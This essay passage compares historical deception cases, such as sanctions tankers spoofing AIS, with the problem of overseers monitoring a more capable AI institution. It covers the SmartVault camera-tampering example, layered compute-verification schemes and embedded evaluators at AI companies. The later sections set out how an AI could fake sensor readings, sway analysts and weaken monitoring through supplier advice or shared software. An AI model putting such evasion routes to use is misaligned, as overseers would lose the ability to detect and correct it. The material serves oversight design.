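Noticing that something is wrong is much easier than finding the truth. In the example with two corrupt thermometers, the readings still disagree, because one honest sensor will cause a disagreement unless the attacker makes the corrupt ones copy its reading. A disagreement may be enough for a treaty inspector to ask for a visit, but an operator who has to decide immediately whether to shut down a reactor needs the actual temperature.

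The limit also applies only to corrupted sensors, and a good decoy can mislead every sensor without corrupting any. An attacker can take over several sensors at once if they share a connection. If three of five sensors send their readings over one cable, an attacker who controls the cable controls a majority of the readings.

### Checking ships against their own reports

Ship tracking is the largest modern test of Jones's advice. Ships carry Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponders, which broadcast their identity, position and course to help prevent collisions. Authorities also use AIS to enforce sanctions and fishing rules, but the crew can switch the transponder off or make it send false data. Satellites provide separate channels, using radar, ordinary cameras, and receivers that pick up a ship's radio and radar emissions.

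Many ships are missing from the transponder record, and the share depends heavily on the type of ship. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (*Nature*, 2024) compared satellite images with vessels' own position reports from 2017 to 2021. It found that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity were missing from public tracking. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) estimates that 87% of fishing vessels in the bay are untracked, compared with 9% of other vessels.

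A ship that sends no transponder signal may be following the rules. International rules require transponders only on passenger ships and on other ships above 300 gross tons on international voyages, or 500 tons otherwise, as *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) explains. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, which a satellite cannot measure directly, so software must estimate it from the radar image before anyone can say that a silent ship should have been transmitting.

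A change in the gap between two channels can be more informative than the size of the gap. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compares radar images of ports with transponder records. At Russia's western ports, the ratio of radar activity to recorded activity roughly doubled, and the gap was largest after the European oil embargo of December 2022. Recorded activity fell while radar activity did not rise, which fits ships switching off their transponders. The statistical evidence is only moderate, because randomly shuffling the data would produce gaps this large about 4 to 6% of the time. The study does not estimate how much oil was involved, but it cites a 2025 estimate that ships sailing with their transponders off carry around two-fifths of recorded seaborne crude.

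#### False positions and borrowed names

Transmitting a false position is riskier than going silent, because another kind of sensor can show that the position is false. In April 2023 the tanker *New Konk*, part of North Korea's sanctions-evading fleet, stopped transmitting in the East China Sea. Ten days later its transponder reported a position off southern China. Hastings, Hasani and Goh (2026) report in *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* that a satellite image showed the ship had never left its original location.

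The *New Konk* also shows how far a deceiver will go to match several channels. It had earlier broadcast an identity number that another tanker, the *Mouson 328*, had given up for a new one. At a Chinese shipyard, workers repainted its red deck green, and it left under yet another name. United Nations investigators still recognised the ship while it was posing as the *Mouson 328*, from a satellite image showing a vessel of its shape and dimensions, which are more expensive to change than paint.

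Russian tankers have used a cruder method. FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), which credits the *Financial Times*, describes how the tanker *Pirop* transmitted two positions about 800 kilometres apart on 27 August. According to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, investigators from Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea using identical spoofing devices. Six of the tankers appeared in two places at once. All the false positions froze at 08:13 Universal Time, without the small variations that a real ship's transponder records on the water.

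That missing jitter is what Jones meant by depth. The false signal gave a plausible position but lacked the small variations of a true one, so investigators could detect it without any satellite picture. A common failure can hurt a deceiver as well as an overseer. The tankers used identical devices, so the frozen signal that exposed one ship also pointed to the others.

Other ships send a true position with a false name. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026), a repost of an iNews article, describes "handshakes" in which a tanker meets a fishing vessel and the two swap transponder identities before parting. A satellite that only checked for a ship at each reported position would miss the swap, but an image or radar reading that showed the ships' sizes could expose it.

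#### What the extra satellites add

Satellites can locate a ship by its radio emissions even if its transponder is off, but the signal does not identify the ship. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, tested how well software could match such detections to transponder tracks. Because the commercial data are not public, they created artificial detections from recorded tracks of cargo ships in American coastal waters, with a typical position error of one kilometre and a gap of three to four hours between satellite passes.

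When several ships were possible matches, a simple method based on closeness in distance and time chose the right one 90% of the time, compared with 86% for the best version of Grimm and colleagues' more elaborate statistical model. Real detections would probably be harder to match, because the researchers had removed tracks with implausible speeds and split others at long gaps. A ship moving at 25 kilometres an hour can also travel 75 kilometres in the three hours between passes.

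Cameras help identify ships, but they need daylight and clear skies. In October 2026 the tracking company Kpler agreed to buy daily images from Airbus to help it find ships that disappear from transponder tracking (Schuler, 2026, *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*). Radar, cameras and radio receivers give an overseer three independent ways to check where a ship is, but only the transponder broadcasts its name. Without that broadcast, the overseer has to infer the name from the ship's appearance or movements.

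#### One false signal, many ships

Ships' transponders get their positions from satellite navigation systems such as GPS. A transmitter on shore can overpower the real signal and make every ship in range report a false position, often without the crews' knowledge. Reports from a hundred ships are then no more reliable than a report from one, because they all depend on the same false signal.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for signs of GPS spoofing in transponder data from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. Their software looked for ships that appeared to exceed 60 knots, cross land, or jump more than five kilometres from their expected path, and then for areas where several ships did so together. It found 31 such areas, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of GPS spoofing. In January 2025,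 ships in one part of the Red Sea seemed to jump onto the same straight lines. The container ship *MSC Antonia* appeared to follow those lines before it ran aground there in May.

The number of ships flagged depends on the threshold for an alarm. The strict setting flagged a ship only if at least 70% of its reported positions over half an hour were implausible, while the loose one needed just a single implausible position. At the monthly peak near the Canary Islands, the strict setting flagged 7 ships and the loose one 403. In the Gulf of Mexico the figures were 13 and 1,196. Raymaker and colleagues had good reason to prefer the strict setting, since their method typically flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand in 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing.

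A similar tool, *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), found recurring spoofing patterns in the Baltic, but it also flagged events near Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may have been data errors. A second kind of sensor would help settle such cases, since a satellite image could show whether the ships were at their reported positions.

The strict setting misses careful spoofing. It would not detect someone who shifted ships' reported positions by four kilometres, or for only 20 minutes, or a single ship that falsified its own position. Raymaker and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum. The tanker count is also a minimum, because it includes only ships whose signals contradicted one another or a photograph. Nobody knows how many false tracks went undetected, so the ship data cannot give a value for q.

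### What the victim already believes

A belief that analysts share may be the hardest common failure to remove, because it affects how they interpret every channel. The usual evidence for the power of such beliefs is Barton Whaley's data on 232 battles. Attackers achieved surprise in 106 of the 110 cases (96%) where their deception fitted what the victim already believed, and in 17 of the 21 (81%) where it did not.

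The difference is probably real, since chance alone would produce one at least this large in that direction only about 2% of the time. But it depends on a few cases. Only eight of these deceptions failed to bring surprise, four in each group, and if Whaley had judged two of the failures in the smaller group differently, that group's success rate would have been 90%. Someone also had to decide, often decades later, what the victim had believed before the battle, and knowing the outcome could influence that decision.

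The high success rates are weak evidence about monitoring. Historians' bias towards successful deceptions may have inflated them, and a surprised commander may have missed the attack for reasons other than deception. Commanders also have to act within hours or days, while a treaty body can spend years comparing samples and photographs. Whaley's comparison does not separate victims with many channels from those with few, so it cannot test Jones's rule. It does suggest that deceivers often succeed even when the victim has no existing false belief to exploit.

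Jones dealt with mistaken beliefs by treating experts as one more channel, usually reliable but sometimes wrong. British chemical weapons specialists dismissed reports of German nerve gas, probably because they had never worked with the substances involved. Other British experts estimated that the V-2 rocket's warhead weighed five to ten tons, but Jones established from decrypted German messages that it weighed no more than one ton.

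### The cases compared

The historical cases do not show a simple relation between the number of channels and the chance of exposure. Satellite photographs alone exposed the deception at Krasnoyarsk, because the 80-metre antenna was too large to turn before a satellite passed. At Biopreparat, the visitors had several channels, but these were not enough because the hosts controlled what they could see and sample. The table includes only deceptions that were eventually discovered or disclosed.

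| Case | What the deceiver controlled | What the monitors missed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Ships, ports, troop movements and diplomatic assurances | The missiles for about a month, and most of the troops | Photographs from a U-2 |
| American inspection test, 1967 | The fake weapons and the laboratories | 38% of fakes even with X-rays, and 180 of 187 falsified operations | X-rays for some fakes; faulty equipment and a careless remark for some falsifications |
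| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Medical records and the official account | Proof of the cause, for more than a decade | A map of the victims, compared with wind records |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1980s | The site and the official explanation | The motive for building it there | Satellite photographs of its position and direction |
| Biopreparat visits, 1991 | Buildings, schedule, staff answers and sampling | Proof of weapons work | Defectors |
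| North Korea, 1992 | The plant, its staff and its records | The amount of undeclared plutonium | Isotopes in dust and waste, and old satellite photographs |
| Pokhran, 1998 | Timing, the look of the site and official statements | The preparations, until too late | The explosions, which seismic stations recorded |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Vehicles, cover and decoys | How few tanks the bombing had destroyed | A search for wrecks on the ground |
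| Volkswagen, 2009–2015 | Software in the cars | High emissions in normal driving | Portable analysers on the road |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | The controllers and the readings they passed on | Why centrifuges were failing | A security company examining faulty computers |
| Ukrainian rocket launchers, 2022 | The appearance of wooden copies | That the targets were fake, by Ukraine's account | Ukraine's own disclosure |
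| Tankers under sanctions, 2023–2026 | Transponders, names and paint | An unknown number of false tracks | Satellite images, and signals too crude to be real |
| AI agents in tests, 2026 | The work they submitted and their accounts of it | An unknown amount of cheating | Full records of their actions |

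## Could a more capable AI institution deceive monitors its overseers own?

Most of the deceivers in these cases knew no more science than their monitors, and some knew less. North Korea, for example, did not realise how much plutonium dust could reveal. If an AI institution were more capable than its overseers, the overseers might be the ones who did not know what was possible.

Imagine an agency that verifies arms-control agreements for several governments. AI systems do almost all of its work, from scheduling satellites to analysing samples and writing the findings. The human overseers can read the findings but cannot fully audit the work behind them, because there is too much of it and some of it is too difficult for them to understand. They therefore set a few simple limits, such as how much computing power the agency may use and which sites it may occupy, and use sensors they own to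 check that the agency complies.

The sensors address only part of the danger. The agency could stay within every limit and still declare a cheating state compliant, and an electricity meter would show nothing unusual. A narrower question is whether the agency could break the limits without its overseers noticing. Nobody has built such an agency, so both sides have to argue from older cases, physics and experiments with weaker AI systems.

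### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, makes the best-known argument against relying on sensors. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI operates the machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted picture people would approve of.

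Some of these plans stop thieves. Others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve of them too because the picture looks the same. This can happen even if nobody gives the AI a hostile goal, because it selects plans by how they look.

Suppose the search finds 400 plans that would look good on camera, and the diamond is gone in 300 of them. A plan picked at random would have a 75% chance of losing the diamond. If extra sensors exposed 99% of the bad plans, 3 would remain alongside the 100 good ones, and the risk would fall to about 3%. But the 99% applies to the plans this search found, and a more powerful search might find many more bad plans that the same sensors miss.

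Christiano and colleagues thought it was sensible to install many independent sensors, including cameras that watch one another, but they would not rely on them, partly because the sensors might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also thought it was unnecessarily dangerous to run an AI that searches for plans to fool people and then keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from it.

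The overseers would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. If the AI predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because a thief will tamper with it, the tampering must appear somewhere in the AI's calculations. A second component, the "reporter", would read those calculations and answer such questions. The overseers would train the reporter on simple situations where they were sure of the answer, and hope that it stayed honest in harder ones.

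Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. An honest reporter translates the AI's own picture of events into terms people understand. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers match until the tampering is too clever for people to notice. Then the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

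Human mistakes in the training data would favour the simulator. If people labelled 1,000 cases and got 10 wrong, an honest reporter would match 990 of the labels and a perfect simulator would match all 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues looked for any case in which a method could fail, however unlikely, so their argument shows that undetected tampering is possible but not how likely it is. They were optimistic about making significant progress within a year, but five years later researchers still have no general solution.

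### What a more capable deceiver could do

Human deceivers often fail because their false signals do not fit together. The tankers in the Black Sea were exposed because their reported positions froze at the same moment. Keeping a false story consistent takes knowledge and a lot of tedious work, and a capable AI institution could supply both in abundance. It could model the whole site and calculate what each meter, camera and infrared sensor should record if the story were true, down to the small fluctuations. It could also easily check that every channel agreed with the others.

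Even if the institution knew what a sensor should show, it would need some way to reach the sensor, its data link or the scene in front of it to fake that reading. Johnston's team defeated every seal it studied, so we can reasonably expect a more capable attacker to find flaws in other monitoring equipment too. Engineers can protect a sensor against the attacks they have thought of, but an institution that understood the sensor better than its designers might find others.

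The institution might also act through people. Sensors need spare parts, calibration and software updates, and someone has to choose the suppliers. If overseers ask the institution for advice on maintenance and suppliers because its advice is usually good, it could use that advice to weaken a monitor years before needing to deceive it.

The overseers' analysts may be easier to influence than their equipment. If the AI institution has been right many times before, an analyst who sees a strange reading will be tempted to ask it for an explanation. Allied inspectors in Germany in the 1920s accepted innocent explanations even from officials they had good reason to distrust, so analysts who trust the institution may accept its explanations more readily.

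The overseers might also lose insiders, who are one of their best sources. Pasechnik and Alibek had worked at Biopreparat, and they exposed it after they left. An AI institution might employ few people who knew anything worth revealing, and thousands of copies of one AI model might all keep the same secret. But a model might instead reveal it, since one model in Vaid's experiments always reported the faulty test. An overseer could require the institution to use several unrelated models and give each one a private way to report misconduct. These models could then act much like insiders, though the overseer would not know how reliable they were.

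### What it would still have to account for

However capable the institution was, it could not change how much heat a megawatt of electricity produces, and nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. It also could not change how much a given piece of equipment weighs or how fast plutonium-241 decays. The institution could falsify a measurement of these things, but the real quantity would still be there for someone else to measure.

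Some of those other measurements are taken by organizations with their own reasons to be accurate. An electricity company meters its customers to bill them, and a customs office weighs freight to collect duty. To hide a large extra load, an institution would have to falsify its overseers' meter and also make the power company's records match the false reading.

Overseers can also keep the sensors' locations secret. Suppose there are 200 places where they could put a sensor, and the institution can falsify readings at 150 of them. If the overseers choose ten places at random, the chance that the institution can falsify all ten is about 5%. If it could falsify readings at 190 places, the chance would rise to about 59%. Secrecy therefore helps a lot against a moderately capable institution, but much less against one that can falsify readings almost everywhere.

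The calculation also assumes that the ten sensors fail independently. The overseers would need to buy them from different makers, send the data by different routes and build some from parts simple enough to check by hand, as Kowitt and colleagues did with their warhead detector.

A deception about a permanent limit has to last. If it carried a 2% chance of exposure each month, the chance of exposure within ten years would be about 91%. One confirmed falsification could also lead the overseers to re-examine everything the agency had told them, so even a small risk might not be worth taking. But the 91% figure assumes that the monthly chances are independent, and they may not be. If the deception exploits a flaw nobody knows about, the total risk of exposure may barely grow over time.

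### Six layers of verification

Researchers have begun to design monitoring for agreements between states about AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for months. An overseer would have to check that the declared computing was what the state said it was, and that there was no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres.

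They propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips log traces of their own work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
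| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place | Needs a trusted set of computers to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and computer intrusion | Hard for other states to check |

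The analog sensors and re-runs of declared work are two weak checks that can support each other. The overseer re-runs a random sample of the declared work on computers it trusts and checks whether the results match. It then adds up all the declared work and compares the total with the power the site used. If the declared work would keep 9,000 chips busy and the power reading suggests 10,000, the other 1,000 are unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this approach, including programs and data designed to pass the re-run while hiding something.

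*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) goes further and mentions hardware that would automatically alert an international authority if it detected unauthorised code. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists attempts to defeat such a system, and developing tamper-proof hardware, as future work. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that a state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress.

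Baker and colleagues consider the layers that depend on people the closest to ready. Those layers would also weaken most if the monitored party were an AI institution with few human staff. The technical layers would work better against such an institution, but many of them do not exist yet, and they were designed to catch states rather than a deceiver that might understand the equipment better than the people who built it.

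### A cap on computing power, checked four ways

Suppose the overseers limit the verification agency to 10,000 AI chips at one site. The limit is only a stand-in for what they care about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly uses a threshold on training computation because approving projects based on a full safety argument would be better but is too hard to specify at present.

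In this invented example, each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the cooling, so the site should use at most 15 megawatts. If the agency secretly doubled the number of chips and ran them all at full load, the site would use 30 megawatts.

| Check | What it would show | What it could miss | Who could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meters | Power drawn from the grid | Power generated on site; computing at another site | Meter makers, repair staff, anyone who controls the data link |
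| Thermal satellites | Heat at known sites and unexpected heat elsewhere | Small increases; what the heat is for | Satellite operators, image analysts |
| Purchase records | Chips sold and delivered | Chips that someone else bought; computing the agency rents | Sellers, shippers, whoever keeps the records |
| Surprise visits | The number and type of machines present | Changes between visits; other sites | Anyone who learns the date, guides, the inspectors themselves |

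A meter accurate to 1% could be wrong by 150 kilowatts at the cap, enough to power 100 chips. The overseers also have to estimate how much power the declared work should use, which is a bigger difficulty because chips do not always run at full load. If that estimate could be wrong by 10%, the agency might hide the use of 1,000 chips without tampering with the meter.

The satellite is much less precise. If the site released its 15 megawatts into a river flowing at ten cubic metres a second, the water would warm by about 0.36 degrees once the heat had mixed in. Doubling the number of chips would raise that to about 0.72 degrees, still less than the one-degree accuracy the IAEA gave for satellite readings in 2011. A satellite would do better at showing that a supposedly empty warehouse was warm. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers.

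Visiting inspectors could open a random sample of servers instead of every one. If 5% of the servers contained undeclared chips, opening 60 at random would give the inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would have to choose the servers themselves and be able to recognise the chips.

The four checks would make it very hard to secretly double the computing at the declared site. The meter would read 30 megawatts, the power company would bill for it, the sellers would have records of another 10,000 chips, and visitors would see them. To hide the increase, the agency would have to corrupt several largely unrelated organisations. A second site in another country would be easier to hide, because the overseers would have no meter there and would not know where to send inspectors. They would have to rely on purchase records, intelligence and the occasional satellite image.

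The agency might also find a weakness shared by several checks at the declared site. If its own software stored the meter readings, matched the invoices and booked the inspectors' flights, the agency could use that software to influence three of the four checks. Overseers could avoid this fairly easily by not giving the agency those tasks, but sticking to that for years would take discipline, because the agency could do them faster.

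Even if a reading of 15 megawatts were accurate, the agency could have become more capable. If better software let each chip do twice as much useful work, the agency could double its output without more chips or power. The overseers would then have to revise the cap, and they might need the agency's help to work out by how much.

### When the overseers need AI to read their sensors

One advantage of a simple limit is that it takes little intelligence to check. A program of a few lines can sound an alarm when a meter reads above 15 megawatts, and a person can read the program and see that it works.

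Working out why an alarm went off is harder. Fifty sensors that report once a second produce 4.3 million readings a day. If one in 10,000 looked odd, the overseers would have about 430 to explain every day, so they would probably want AI analysts. The agency's own AI would have the most information about the site, but using it would let the monitored party interpret the readings. An older and weaker model might be easier to trust but worse at detecting a clever deception. A model from another developer could be just as capable, but it might have been trained on much of the same data and make the same mistakes.

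Overseers could test their AI analysts by planting false readings. If the analysts caught 95 of 100, the overseers would know roughly how well they detect deceptions that people can invent. The test would reveal less about deceptions that only a more capable institution could invent, and the analysts might recognise the planted readings as a test. A better test would use the most capable AI available to design the false readings, under the overseers' control and on a copy of the system.

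METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, faced a mild version of this problem when it investigated the AI company Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it needed mostly for data analysis. This does not mean the models distorted the results, but an evaluator who wanted to rule that out could repeat the most important calculations with ordinary software or another company's model.

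### Evaluators inside AI companies

METR's work at Anthropic is also one of the closest existing equivalents to human overseers inside an AI institution. The comparison is loose because people still run Anthropic and OpenAI, but the evaluators monitor a company that knows far more than they do and owns the building where they work.

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators would have to work inside the company to see it.

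#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides the equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides which material falls into those categories.

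METR soon found a difference between Anthropic's public risk report in August and the private version, which outsiders could not have seen. In the public report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version left out doubts that a reader would have wanted to know about, though it was not clearly false.

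Anthropic then redacted METR's own findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except what METR noted in the text.

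Anthropic has a real reason to redact, much like a state's reason for shielding secrets during a nuclear inspection. But readers still cannot tell a necessary redaction from a convenient one, so they have to trust METR, which saw the evidence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they should not. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and points out that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

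The last of these objections is the strongest. METR was willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which counts against the charge that it is too friendly, but an evaluator that loses access can no longer report on what happens inside the company. North Korea could also refuse inspectors, but the IAEA could cite a legal agreement and report the refusal to the Security Council. Anthropic has said it will propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

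#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has loosened its terms for outside assessors in one respect. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under these agreements, the assessors write their own reports, though OpenAI can ask for redactions.

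| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, with staff OpenAI has approved |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past records |
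| Limits on publication | Redaction of confidential information; restrictions on using what employees say | Redaction of non-public information; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain its working conditions an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to list the access Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused. It also says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

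Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects the company from careless remarks and misunderstandings. But under such a rule, the visitors to Koltsovo in 1991 could not have published the technical staff's admission about smallpox without other evidence.

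Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) had similar concerns. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

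*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that someone else could exploit, but it mainly helps OpenAI when the finding is that the company misled the public.

Under Transluce's agreement, the complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see what the public cannot. This only partly solves the problem of redaction, because the committee still belongs to the organisation being assessed. A government body would be more independent.

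#### What evaluators could check in an AI institution

If AI systems took over the work of such a company, they might prepare the records evaluators see, run the computers evaluators use and recommend which passages to redact. Every current restriction has a plausible human reason, and an AI institution could offer the same reasons. The evaluators would then be in much the same position as the American inspectors of 1967, who worked in laboratories their hosts controlled.

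In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem, arguing that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. By that standard, a claim to be within a cap of 10,000 chips is a good one to monitor, because an inspector could show that it was false. Better access would not let an inspector do the same for "our models are under control", because that claim is too imprecise. Cotra, who helped write both the SmartVault report and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too.

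### Where the two sides part

Some of the disagreement is about what the overseers need to know. People who trust sensors tend to think of quantities, such as megawatts, while people who distrust them tend to think of purposes, such as whether an agency's findings are honest. Those who trust sensors have the better case on quantities, at least at sites the overseers know about. But nobody has proposed a sensor that would detect a dishonest finding, and an institution could produce dishonest findings without ever exceeding its cap.

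They also disagree about how much assurance is enough. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, while Baker and colleagues want enough overlapping checks for states to be confident. A high chance of catching cheating within a month may be enough if a week of cheating would do little harm, but not if the harm were irreversible.

Neither side can say whether a very capable institution would find a flaw that all the sensors share. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by building a small site with a meter, heat sensors and independent records, then letting the strongest available AI try to hide a known load from a team using weaker AI. If the stronger AI kept failing even as the gap in capability grew, the case for sensors would be much stronger. If it succeeded in a way nobody had listed, overseers would have less reason to trust any fixed set of instruments.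 Even repeated failures would leave some doubt, because an AI that recognised the test might hold back.

The hardest disagreement to settle is over how the overseers will behave. The case for sensors depends on people continuing to pay for equipment that almost never finds anything, refusing the institution's help with it, and acting on a reading they cannot explain. By the time a strange reading appears, they may depend on the institution for work that nobody else can do. Shutting it down over that one reading would be expensive, which would give them their own reasons to accept an innocent explanation.
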